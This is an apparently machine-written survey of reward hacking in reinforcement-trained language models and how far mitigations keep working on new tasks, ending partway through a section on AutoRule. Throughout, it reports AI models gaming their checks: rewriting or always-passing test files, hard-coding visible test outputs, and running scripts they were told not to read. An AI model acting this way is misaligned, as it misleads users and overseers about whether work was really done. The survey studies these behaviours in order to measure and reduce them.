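# Out-of-distribution robustness of reward-hacking mitigations in reinforcement-trained language models

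## Reward hacking and the ways of training against it

Reward hacking occurs when a machine learning model gets a high training reward without doing what its designers wanted the reward to measure. It is an old problem in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scores on its attempts. It now matters for large language models because developers use reinforcement learning to teach them mathematics, programming and general helpfulness. Researchers have proposed many changes to training, called mitigations, to reduce reward hacking. A mitigation may work well on the training tasks and still fail on tasks that differ from them, called out-of-distribution (OOD) tasks.

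### How reinforcement learning changes a language model

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Developers usually add supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Reinforcement learning comes next and doesn't need such examples. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and a grader gives each response a number, the reward. An update then changes the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its output) to make higher-scoring responses more probable and lower-scoring ones less so. The process then repeats with the updated model.

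The grader may be a reward model (a network trained on human comparisons between responses) or a second language model prompted to act as a judge. Where answers are checkable, the grader can be a simple program, and the method is then called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a large RLVR run by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 responses to each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of more than five million graded responses. Accuracy on a competition mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Generating that many responses can also expose flaws in the grading that no designer noticed.

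DeepSeek's algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which its researchers had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO judges each response against the others sampled for the same prompt. If a group of G responses earns rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the response more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. Suppose 4 of 16 programs pass their tests and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each passing program has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. A program that passed by cheating gets the same +1.73 as an honest one.

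Two properties of the formula affect hacking. When all the responses in a group score the same, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group, however many of the responses were wrong, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation also biases training by giving extra weight to prompts on which nearly all responses fail or nearly all succeed. If only one response out of 16 passes, its advantage is about +3.87, more than twice that of a pass in the earlier example, and on a hard problem that single pass may well be a hack.

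Many training runs add a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. KL divergence measures how far the trained model's distribution over responses has moved from that of a fixed reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. Training then maximises the expected reward minus β times this divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The rationale is that a grader built around the original model's responses is most reliable close to them. However, the penalty also limits how much the model can learn. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) notes that the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models dropped the penalty for rule-based rewards. DeepSeek kept a small one in R1 (β = 0.001) but replaced the reference model every 400 steps, so the reference moved along with the trained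 model.

The KL penalty also cannot, in the ideal case, change the ratio between two responses that earn the same reward. The ideal solution gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times e^(r/β). With β = 0.5, this multiplies the probability of a response with reward 1, relative to one with reward 0, by about 7.4. But if the reference model wrote nine honest solutions for every hack that passes the same test, the ideal trained model does too, at any value of β. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) uses this as a baseline for RLVR, in which training leaves the share of hacks among rewarded responses unchanged. Actual training takes finite steps on weights that all prompts share, and it sometimes raises that share and sometimes lowers it.

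### Proxy reward and true reward

The proxy reward is the score that training optimises. The true reward measures whether the model really did the task, and it is not used in training, often because computing it takes too many resources. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small programming task in which both rewards are exact. The model must combine a given set of numbers, using each once, into an expression that equals a target. It works with solution.py, which states the problem and leaves a blank for the expression, and test.py, which checks the result. The proxy reward is 1 if test.py returns True. The true reward is 1 only if the expression solves the problem as originally set.

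If the numbers are 2, 3 and 7 and the target is 13, the expression 2 × 3 + 7 earns both rewards. But the model can also change the target in solution.py to 12 and submit 2 + 3 + 7, or rewrite test.py so that it always returns True. Both count as hacks because the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. A loophole is the flaw that makes a hack possible, in this case the model's permission to edit both files. A loophole does not guarantee hacking. When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight off-the-shelf models on the proxy reward, two learned to hack and the other six got better at the arithmetic.

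Loopholes in learned graders are harder to see. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), sorts hacks by what they exploit. Some exploit surface features that tend to go with high scores, such as length or flattery. Others use reasoning shortcuts that a check of the final answer cannot catch, exploit a judge's biases, or tamper with the environment, as in the rewritten test. Hacking can occur even when the judge has the answer key. Ackermann and colleagues trained a small model on school mathematics with such a judge model, and the true reward still collapsed in the run without their mitigation.

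*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of how the proxy reward diverges from the true reward. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human raters, and its "gold" score served as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from the labels and served as proxies. As the researchers optimised a language model against a proxy, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, peaked and then fell, a pattern known as the overoptimisation curve.

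They also fitted formulas to it. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For reinforcement learning the gold score, counted from zero at the start, followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are fitted constants (this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty). For best-of-n sampling, in which the weights stay fixed and the grader picks the best of n responses, it followed R(d) = d(α − βd). Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak. With best-of-n it lies at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the formula puts the gain back at zero. With reinforcement learning the peak lies at d = e^(α/β − 1) and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. Larger proxies and more comparison data both gave better gold scores. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score available at a given distance from the start. Its effect resembled stopping the run early,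 though Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the exercise with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. Under this law, the useful divergence grows only with the logarithm of the data, so a 500-fold increase from 600 comparisons to 300,000 about doubles it. The law is less certain for full training runs, because the tests selected or reweighted sampled responses and did not train a model by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek did encounter the falling part of the curve in its work on R1, where performance on Codeforces programming problems fell as the score from the helpfulness reward model rose.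 In the second stage of R1's reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

### Families of mitigation

Mitigations differ mainly in which part of the training process they change. Three families change the score. Rule-based rewards replace a learned grader with explicit criteria that a program or a language model checks. DeepSeek used them for reasoning tasks, with one reward for a correct answer and another for correct formatting, because it had seen models hack learned reward models in large training runs. Penalties keep the existing reward and subtract from it when a detector flags a particular hack. In Countdown-Code, hacking requires editing a file, so the detector can simply compare the files. The third family improves the grader or varies it during training, so that no single flaw can be exploited for long. For example, *DeepSeekMath*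 describes an iterative version of GRPO that keeps retraining the reward model on responses from the current model.

Filtering removes hacks from the SFT data before reinforcement learning begins. Developers often produce SFT examples with a stronger model and keep those that pass the test, but this also keeps successful hacks. About 1.2% of the examples that Khalifa and colleagues retained this way were hacks. Altered prompts change the instructions that the model sees during training. Some forbid the hack, while inoculation prompting openly asks for it during training and drops the request at test time, in the hope that the model will hack only when asked.

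The last family of methods constrains the weight updates themselves. It includes the KL penalty and the gradient regularisation of Ackermann and colleagues, which steers training towards solutions where small changes in the weights barely alter the reward. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) projects each update onto directions estimated from a short phase of training on clean data. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) steers what the model learns from responses that a detector flags into a separate set of added weights, which developers can later remove. Hacks that the detector misses still update both the removable weights and the ones developers keep.

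### Why behaviour on new tasks is the practical question

All of these measures act before or during training. The penalty, the improved grader and the special prompt are gone once training ends, so any protection they give users must come from what the model learned. Developers can also run a monitor on a deployed model, but that is a separate safeguard with its own failures.

Training against a reward hack can leave it unclear what the model learned. A model that lost reward whenever it edited a test file may have learned to solve the problem, or only to leave test files alone. In either case it would show no hacks on the training tasks. The difference would appear on a task where the test file is locked but the prompt shows the expected outputs, because a model that had learned only to leave test files alone might write a program that copies those outputs. Users bring many kinds of tasks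 that training never included, and current models do look for shortcuts on them. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that nearly every leading coding model tested tried to recover the answer to hard, unseen problems instead of deriving it.

Reward hacking can carry over to new tasks, and mitigations can aim to prevent this. In an early experiment in 2024, researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on four sets of multiple-choice tasks whose scoring favoured bad behaviour, such as agreeing with the user's stated opinion. They sampled five answers to each question, fine-tuned the model on the best-scoring one, and repeated this for 15 rounds. On four datasets not used in training, hacking became 2.6 times as frequent on average, with increases ranging from 1 to 19 percentage points. *School of Reward Hacks* later reported that GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 models fine-tuned on harmless hacks also hacked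 in new settings and preferred less knowledgeable graders.

A model that learns one reward hack in training can use a different one on new tasks. Khalifa and colleagues trained models on Countdown-Code and tested them on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. The SFT examples had taught the models to override the checking function, but on HumanEval they wrote the visible test values directly into their programs. Among Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that were hacks rose from 0.04 before this training to 0.41 after SFT and reinforcement learning. Another language model identified the hacks, and its agreement with human annotators was moderate to substantial, so the size of the rise is less certain than its direction.

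Li and colleagues propose a mechanism for how a hack spreads between prompts, based on a toy model small enough to compute exactly. The model learned 64 multiplication problems under a checker that also accepted one wrong answer per problem. Because all problems share the same weights, training on a problem that accepts a given wrong answer raises that answer's probability on every problem, and training on a problem that rejects it lowers it. At the start, wrong answers made up about 13% of the rewarded probability. After training, the share was 2.5% when each wrong answer was accepted on a single problem, and averaged 16% when all 64 problems accepted the same one. The second figure varied widely between runs, with a median of 11%, and depended on the size of the training steps. Giving each problem its own copy of the weights removed the difference. It is still a conjecture that the same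 balance governs real models, which are vastly larger.

Model families also seem to differ in how readily hacking carries over to new problems. For *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, and found it harder than expected to get models to hack through reinforcement learning. The group suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a habit of hacking from one coding problem to the next. In its fine-tuning experiments, GPT-OSS models carried the habit over much more readily. A model that rarely hacks on new tasks after a mitigation might therefore have hacked just as rarely without it.

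## What it means for protection to carry over to new data

Researchers test whether a mitigation's protection carries over by comparing a mitigated and an unmitigated run on tasks that differ from the training tasks. The result depends on how the tasks differ and on what the researchers count as protection. Studies differ on both, so "OOD robustness" can mean different things in different papers.

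### Four ways a test can differ from training

The smallest change is to the prompts. The model gets new problems in the same domain, with the same loophole and grader. If they also come from the same source as the training problems, the test is still in-distribution. It becomes OOD when the problems differ in some respect, such as difficulty, and difficulty alone can bring hacking back. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares standard and harder versions of tasks for agents, which are models that act through software tools. Both versions have the same interface and exploits, but the harder ones take more work to solve honestly. None of the 13 models hacked less on the harder versions, and some that had never hacked on the standard ones occasionally did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 1.8%, an increase too small to be statistically significant on its own. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*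 (2026), most models also hacked more as puzzles got harder, with fewer guesses in Wordle or more disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Whether a harder puzzle is still a prompt "of the same kind" is debatable, but a test of problems that the model can easily solve gives it little reason to hack.

A new task domain changes the subject matter or the type of work. The apparent similarity of two domains is a poor guide to how much carries over between them. *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a study of how agents trained in one environment perform in others, found that neither realism nor similar wording was the main factor. Training on Sokoban, a simple box-pushing puzzle, led to better results in a simulated science laboratory than training on more realistic household tasks. The study measured task success, so it is only indirect evidence about hacking. A new domain also tends to bring new loopholes.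 When Khalifa and colleagues moved from Countdown-Code to HumanEval, both the type of work and the models' hack changed, so either change could explain a difference in hacking rate.

A new loophole can also appear in a familiar domain. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) ran four leading models on three coding benchmarks with different loopholes. The models hacked 78–100% of the tasks in *ImpossibleBench* (2025), whose tests contradict the instructions so that a model can pass only by cheating, but at most 2% of those in EvilGenie. The third benchmark, Roth and colleagues' own, leaves the reference solution and the tests in a folder that the model can open. GLM-5.2 hacked more often than the other three models on this benchmark, but less often than them on ImpossibleBench. A hacking rate therefore depends on both the model and the loophole, and a low rate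 on one loophole is weak evidence about another.

Sometimes it is unclear whether a loophole is new. Roth and colleagues told the models in one condition not to read the contents of the folder. In one run, GLM-5.2 executed the scripts inside it and then reasoned that the instruction forbade reading them but not running them. The instruction failed if running the scripts counts as the same loophole, but if it counts as a different one, the instruction worked and was too narrow. The same ambiguity applies to a penalty for one specific way of tampering with a test.

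The last kind of change is a new grader. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems with language models as judges, and tracked which faulty answer pattern took over. The outcome depended both on how often the judge wrongly accepted a pattern and on how readily the model produced it. In 5 of the 12 main runs, the pattern that took over did not rank highest on either measure. A judge that makes different errors can therefore favour a hack that the mitigation never had to counter, and the judge's error rates alone are not enough to predict which one.

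A new grader does not always mean a shift in the data. If researchers regrade a set of finished responses with a stronger judge, the measured amount of hacking may change a lot because the measurement has improved, even though the model and its responses are the same. A test of robustness to a new grader would measure whether the behaviors that earned undeserved high scores from the training judge also earn them from the new one.

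### Tests that contain no loophole

Some OOD tests give the model no way to hack, so they cannot measure how often it would. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained small models on LeetCode programming problems and let them rewrite the test function. Their mitigation reduces a response's advantage when the model's activations resemble those for sentences about taking shortcuts. They measured the hacking rate on LeetCode problems with the test function still writable. They locked the test function for the OOD tests, HumanEval and a similar set called MBPP, and measured accuracy instead.

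For Phi-4-mini, the mitigation cut the hacking rate on LeetCode from 99.9% to 24.9% and raised accuracy on HumanEval from 57.3% to 65.2%. A copy trained with the test function locked, which closed the loophole, scored 68.2% on HumanEval. The open loophole had therefore lowered accuracy by 10.9 points, and the mitigation recovered 7.9 of them, or 72%.

The HumanEval scores measure the lasting damage that hacking during training did to programming ability. The unmitigated model spent much of its training rewriting tests and ended up worse at programming than the copy that couldn't rewrite them. The scores don't show how often either model would rewrite a test if it could. Wu and Tang therefore provide evidence about in-distribution hacking and OOD programming ability, but not about OOD hacking.

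When a test does contain a loophole, its plain score can mislead in the other direction, because successful hacks raise it. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) gave leading models hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and looked for solutions that relied on guessing or brute search where the problem called for a derivation. The strictest version of an instruction against such shortcuts cut accuracy from 41.5% to 33.3%. Accuracy counting only properly derived answers fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. The models also declined to answer 22.5% of the time, which they never did without the instruction. Most of the lost score had come from shortcuts, so the plain score greatly exaggerates the harm the instruction did.

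### Measures of hacking and of quality

Studies of mitigations use at least six measures, which need different things from the test.

| Measure | Calculation | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking rate | hacks ÷ responses in a stated group | a loophole and a way to detect its use |
| Proxy–gold gap | training judge's score − gold judge's score | two judges for the same responses |
| Share of criteria wrongly credited | criteria that the training judge accepts and the gold judge rejects ÷ all criteria | a rubric and two judges |
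| Fall from peak quality | highest gold score in the run − gold score at the end | repeated tests during training |
| Share of seeds that end in hacking | runs above a chosen hacking rate ÷ all runs | many repeated runs |
| Benchmark score | tasks passed ÷ all tasks | correct answers or reliable tests |

The hacking rate is the most direct measure of whether protection carries over, but its accuracy depends on the detector. Roth and colleagues log every access to the planted files, which is reliable but misses any other kind of hack. Ren and colleagues use a panel of language models, which caught 61% of the hacks that human experts had identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. The rate also depends on what counts as hacking. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks. In one task, agents often read the test labels, but the judges were instructed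 to count this as hacking only if the final solution used the labels. The hacking rate on that task was 16.3%, compared with 82.5% on another.

The size of the proxy–gold gap is hard to interpret because one judge may consistently give higher scores than the other. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies both judges every 20 training steps and therefore looks only at whether the two scores diverge. A constant difference between the judges cannot make the gold score fall while the proxy score rises. Comparing the gaps of two runs also cancels a constant bias, but not a bias towards a particular writing style, and a mitigation may well change the model's style.

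If all criteria had equal weight, the gap would equal the share of criteria wrongly credited minus the share wrongly denied. With unequal weights, the measures can rank mitigations differently. Yang and colleagues tested a method that leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step. For a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions, leaving out about 30% of the rubric gave a smaller gap than leaving out about 50% (43.2 points against 44.4). But leaving out about 50% gave a smaller share of wrongly credited criteria (41.2% against 45.9%) and a higher gold score.

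*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures a similar gap without judges. Coding agents see tests of individual features, and hidden tests check whether the features work in combination. The gap is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap as reward hacking, since the specification already requires the features to work together. Khalifa and colleagues argue against this kind of inference because ordinary bugs produce the same result. One of their examples is a program that adds up separate time intervals correctly but miscounts overlapping ones. The gap matters to the software's users whatever its cause, but it is too broad a measure of hacking.

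The drop from peak quality depends on how long training lasts and on how much the run learned, since a run that learned little has gained little quality that it could lose. A mitigation that only slows learning can therefore look protective on this measure. The measured drop also tends to be larger than the real one, because the peak is the highest of many noisy measurements.

The share of seeds is useful when runs tend to hack either always or never. An average hacking rate of 50% over ten seeds could mean that every run hacks half the time, or that five runs always hack and five never do. *SimHack* (2026), which tries to predict when hacking will begin, includes a set of training runs with 10 seeds per model. Even with 10 seeds, the share can only change in steps of 10 percentage points.

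### The denominator of a hacking rate

The group of responses in the denominator can decide which of two models appears to hack more. Khalifa and colleagues count hacks only among solutions that pass the visible tests. Otherwise, they argue, a model that failed every test would have a hacking rate of zero simply because it was incompetent. Ren and colleagues report rates both among all answers and among correct ones, and the order of two leading models reverses:

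| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 19.6% | 42.0% |
| Shortcuts among all answers | 35.7% | 20.9% |
| Shortcuts among correct answers | 19.0% | 21.2% |
| Answers both correct and reached by a shortcut, among all answers | 3.8% | 8.9% |

GPT-5.2 took shortcuts far more often, but most of them led to wrong answers. The small difference in the third row may not be real, given the detector's errors, but GPT-5.2's excess of 15 points clearly disappears. In the last row, which follows from the published accuracy figures, Claude Opus 4.7's rate is more than twice GPT-5.2's. The second row is the best guide to how often a model tries a shortcut, and the third to how far its correct answers can be trusted. The last row matters most for training because it covers the hacks that a check of the final answer would reward.

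A hacking rate also depends on whether it includes runs in which the model does nothing. In *BAITBENCH*, 99 of the 178 judged runs of Kimi K2.5 produced no experiments. The model hacked in 37 of the other 79, a rate of 46.8%. If none of the idle runs counted as hacks, the rate over all 178 would be 21%. A mitigation that made the model give up more often would lower this second rate without making the model more honest when it did work.

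### Calculating how much protection carries over

Let U be the hacking measure for the unmitigated run, M the measure for the mitigated run and B the measure for the model before reinforcement learning. The protective effect in and out of distribution is

E_in = U_in − M_in

E_OOD = U_OOD − M_OOD

and the fraction retained is

F = E_OOD / E_in

For a measure on which higher is better, such as the gold score, the subtraction runs the other way.

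The fraction retained has a ceiling when the unmitigated model rarely hacks on the new test. Suppose a mitigation cuts hacking from 90% to 10% in-distribution, and the unmitigated rate OOD is only 20%. Even if the mitigation removed all OOD hacking, F would be just 20/80, or 25%. It therefore helps to calculate a second quantity for each test separately, the share of training-induced hacking removed:

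S = (U − M) / (U − B)

S is 1 if the mitigated model hacks no more than it did before reinforcement learning, and 0 if the mitigation made no difference. S is unstable when U is close to B, because training then added hardly any hacking for the mitigation to remove.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a method that trains one model to find exploits in a reward model and another, the auditor, to recognise them. The auditor then reduces the reward for suspicious responses. An auditor trained on coding exploits cut the rate of gaming code tests from 61.3% to 19.6%, while one trained on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) cut it only to 48.2%. These are reductions of 41.7 and 13.1 percentage points, so the sycophancy auditor gave 31% as much protection as the coding auditor. The rate before reinforcement learning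 was 4.2%, so training without an auditor raised it by 57.1 points. The coding auditor removed 73% of that increase and the sycophancy auditor removed 23%.

Results were better for other pairs of domains. When tested on sycophancy, an auditor trained on sycophancy removed 94% of the increase caused by training, and one trained on excessive length removed 84%. The unmitigated figures come from ordinary reinforcement learning on each task, so these percentages probably measure how well the auditor transfers, not whether a model trained under it would behave well in a new domain once the auditor is removed.

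A model can improve out of distribution (OOD) and still retain little protection, as an invented example shows. A developer trains a coding model on problems with tests the model can edit, once with a mitigation and once without. The OOD evaluation has a different loophole. Figures are shares of all responses.

| | Before training | Unmitigated | Mitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks, in-distribution | 2% | 80% | 8% |
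| Hacks, OOD | 4% | 40% | 34% |
| Honest solutions, OOD | 30% | 35% | 45% |

The mitigation's protective effect shrinks from 72 points in-distribution to 6 points OOD, so the model retains 8% of it. The mitigation removed 92% of training-induced hacking in-distribution and 17% OOD. The developer could still truthfully report that it raised honest performance OOD by 10 points. Counting only responses that pass the tests would also make the OOD result look better, because hacking would fall from 53% to 43%, but more than half of that drop comes from the additional honest solutions in the denominator.

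### Separating protection from greater ability

Even the 6 points may not be protection, because the mitigated model solves more problems honestly and so has fewer occasions to hack. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) dealt with a similar difficulty in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They tested 204 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and on other image sets. In their example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the new one, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the new images, but mostly because it was more accurate to begin with.

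Their solution is a measure called effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard test and acc₂ is its accuracy on the new one. The function β predicts acc₂ from acc₁, using a line fitted to 78 ordinary models on a transformed scale. A positive ρ means that the model does better on the new data than its standard accuracy would predict. Taori and colleagues also calculate relative robustness, the change in acc₂ when a robustness method is added to a given model. They want a useful method to improve both measures, but the two can conflict. On one test with video frames, models trained to resist tiny malicious changes to images had an average ρ of +6.7 points but a relative robustness of −8.5. These models did better on the new data than their standard accuracy predicted, but worse than the models they started from.

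Most methods intended to improve robustness had little or no positive ρ on natural changes in the data. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the main exception, though it did not always help.

The measure is reliable only when the fitted line describes the relationship between in-distribution and OOD accuracy well. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found strong correlations between the two across many models and datasets, but weaker ones for some artificial image corruptions and for tissue classification. Shi, Carlini and Balashankar (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that the measure also depends on the choice of in-distribution test. Some models that had looked unusually robust when ImageNet was the only baseline lost much of their advantage when the baseline included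 tests that matched their own training data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can reverse the correlation, so that models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse OOD. They report that this can also happen when the data contain shortcut features.

The idea is unlikely to work well for hacking if applied in the most direct way, which is to fit a line to many unmitigated runs and use it to predict a model's OOD hacking rate from its in-distribution rate. A mitigation directly reduces in-distribution hacking, possibly to near zero, where there may be no comparable unmitigated runs. A model that has learned only to leave test files alone would also have a very low in-distribution rate, even though what it learned has no bearing on other loopholes.

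Predicting hacking from ability is more promising, and some evidence suggests that better models hack less because they have less need to. When Wu and Tang switched the training problems from medium and hard to easy and medium, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never settled into hacking, though a weaker Llama model still did. When they limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, both models turned to hacking sooner. This second experiment is the strongest evidence because it changed the supply of honest reward while keeping the model the same.

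Zhao and colleagues also found smaller gaps in stronger models, but this is partly because of how the gap is calculated. Nearly every model passed almost all the visible tests, so the gap was close to 100% minus the pass rate on the hidden tests, and a model that is better at programming has a smaller gap almost by definition.

*ImpossibleBench* reports the opposite trend, with stronger models generally cheating more. Its tasks have no honest solution, so greater ability can only help a model find a way to cheat. The relation between ability and hacking therefore depends on the test, and no single line can serve as β for all of them. Researchers would have to fit a separate line for each benchmark, using enough unmitigated runs from models of varying ability.

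A simpler correction splits the hacking rate in two. Let s be the share of responses that are honest solutions, and q the share of the remaining responses that are hacks. Then the hacking rate among all responses is

h = (1 − s) × q

A more able model has a higher s, which lowers h even if q stays the same. In the invented example, the unmitigated and mitigated models both hack on about 62% of the problems they don't solve honestly (q is 40/65 and 34/55, respectively), so greater ability accounts for the whole protective effect out of distribution.

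Ren and colleagues compare how often models take a shortcut when they have no properly derived correct answer. GPT-4.1 did so in 64% of such cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24%. Across models, this share fell steeply as accuracy rose (a correlation of −0.86). Stronger models therefore tended to hack less even when stuck, but the correlation can't show whether this came from their greater capability or from better training against shortcuts.

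The correction is also biased, because the problems that a more capable model leaves unsolved are harder on average, and harder problems lead to more hacking. As a result, q can rise even if the model would behave the same on any given problem. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the two runs only on problems that neither solves honestly, if enough remain.

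## Rewards built from written rules

The argument that rule-based rewards protect a model outside its training data has three premises: a yes-or-no rule is easier to judge than overall quality, easier judgements leave fewer grading errors for the model to exploit, and a model that never learned a shortcut cannot carry it to other tasks.

The last premise is nearly true by definition, but it covers only the shortcuts that the rules kept out of training. A model may have learned others in pretraining or supervised fine-tuning, and it may learn new ones from the rules themselves.

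DeepSeek's training of R1 is the best-known case of a developer choosing rules over learned reward models. For mathematics, a program compared the model's final answer, given in a set format, with the correct one. For programming, it compiled the code and ran it on test cases. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that DeepSeek chose rules because it had seen reward hacking, and because retraining a reward model takes a lot of computing power and complicates training. For general requests, where preferences are harder to write down, DeepSeek used reward models. It trained the one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses, and kept the preferred and rejected responses similar in length so that the reward model would not learn to favour long answers. The example therefore supports using rules for tasks with an answer key, but does not show whether they work for other tasks.

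### How well language models judge single rules

If no program can check a rule, a language model has to. There is good evidence that language models are unreliable judges of overall quality. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had judges rate the same responses ten times each, and even the most consistent judges gave their own most common rating only 70–80% of the time.

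Judges do much better on specific criteria. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for writing software specifications, judges made each of 39,698 yes-or-no decisions nine times, and two judgements of the same decision agreed 94% of the time on average. A single judgement also matched a human reviewer about as often (89.9%) as two human reviewers matched each other (89.6%). *ResearchRubrics* (2025) reports that moving from three grades to two raised agreement between model and human graders by about 20 points, to between 0.72 and 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Much of that increase may be due to chance, since graders guessing at random also agree more often when they have fewer options. The *SLR-Eval* result is stronger evidence because agreement stayed high after a correction for chance.

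However, the advantage depends on the criterion. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found high agreement on observable features, such as whether a response refuses a request, and concluded that judges are less suited to nuanced criteria. It also warns that raw agreement is misleadingly high when nearly all verdicts are the same. Brevity seems especially hard to judge. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), language models graded explanations of software failures. They matched human verdicts 74–88% of the time on criteria about causes and useful actions, but only about 58% of the time on brevity, where they were more lenient than the humans and passed around 90% of the explanations. The first premise therefore holds for narrow, observable rules, but much less clearly for rules about style.

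### How AutoRule builds its reward

Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AutoRule*, extended rule-based rewards to general helpfulness without having experts write the rules. They took 256 prompts from UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and asked DeepSeek-R1 to explain why the preferred response had won. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and they had it extract from each piece of reasoning rule-like statements that a judge could assess objectively. R1 then merged the duplicates, which typically shrank the collection to 1–2% of its original size and left 25 rules.

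During training, a smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, acts as the verifier. It reads each response and answers yes (1) or no (0) for every rule. The rule score is the mean of these answers over all K rules:

r_rule = (s₁ + … + s_K) / K

The total reward adds a scaled version of this to the reward model's score r_RM and subtracts the KL penalty:

r = (10 × r_rule − 7.5) + r_RM − β × KL

The rule part runs from −7.5 to 2.5, so each of the 25 rules is worth 0.4 points. Wang and Xiong chose the constants to make the rule score about the same size as the reward model's score. The −7.5 doesn't affect the advantages under GRPO, because it cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group's mean. The factor of 10 matters because it determines how often the rule score can reverse the reward model's ranking. Wang and Xiong sampled only two responses per prompt, so GRPO gives the higher-scoring one a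 fixed positive advantage and the other an equal negative advantage, however large the gap between them. For example, if the reward model scores response A 1 point above response B, but B satisfies four more rules, B gains 1.6 points on A with scaling and scores higher overall. Without scaling, B gains only 0.16 points and A still scores higher.

The final version of the verifier's prompt adds the condition that a response must satisfy a rule concisely to get a yes. This makes brevity part of all 25 rules, so a response that the verifier judges wordy throughout can lose all 10 points even if it otherwise satisfies every rule.

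Wang and Xiong argue that the yes-or-no format makes the verifier err less often, which reduces hacking. To test its consistency, they asked it the same questions 100 times about 20 responses. On average, 83.6% of the answers matched the more common one (the lowest possible figure is 50%). Some of that consistency probably comes from rules that don't apply, because the prompt tells the verifier to treat them as satisfied. A rule about translation, for instance, is irrelevant to most requests. A consistent verifier can also be wrong. This verifier ran without randomness during training, so it always gave the same response the same verdict, and a model can learn to exploit a recurring error.

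Several of the rules are also broad. One requires enough detail that the user needs no follow-up, and another requires a balance between thoroughness and brevity. Because AutoRule adds its rules to a learned reward model, every flaw in that model remains in the total reward. The rules can outweigh a shortcut that the reward model favours, but they don't remove it, so the third premise doesn't strictly apply to AutoRule.

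### Results on familiar and new prompts

Wang and Xiong trained Llama-3-8B on about 33,000 UltraFeedback prompts and compared AutoRule with four baselines that used the same reward model. The first used PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, and the second used plain GRPO. The third added a length penalty, which subtracts half a point from a response's reward for every 300 tokens beyond a target of 300. The fourth, called "length control", used GRPO with more conservative settings, mainly a lower learning rate and a KL penalty five times as strong.

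The in-distribution test used held-out UltraFeedback prompts. GPT-4o judged how often each model's responses beat those of the SFT model it was trained from. The OOD test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a GPT-4 judge compares responses to 805 instructions from another source. This test compared each model with both the SFT model and GPT-4 Turbo.

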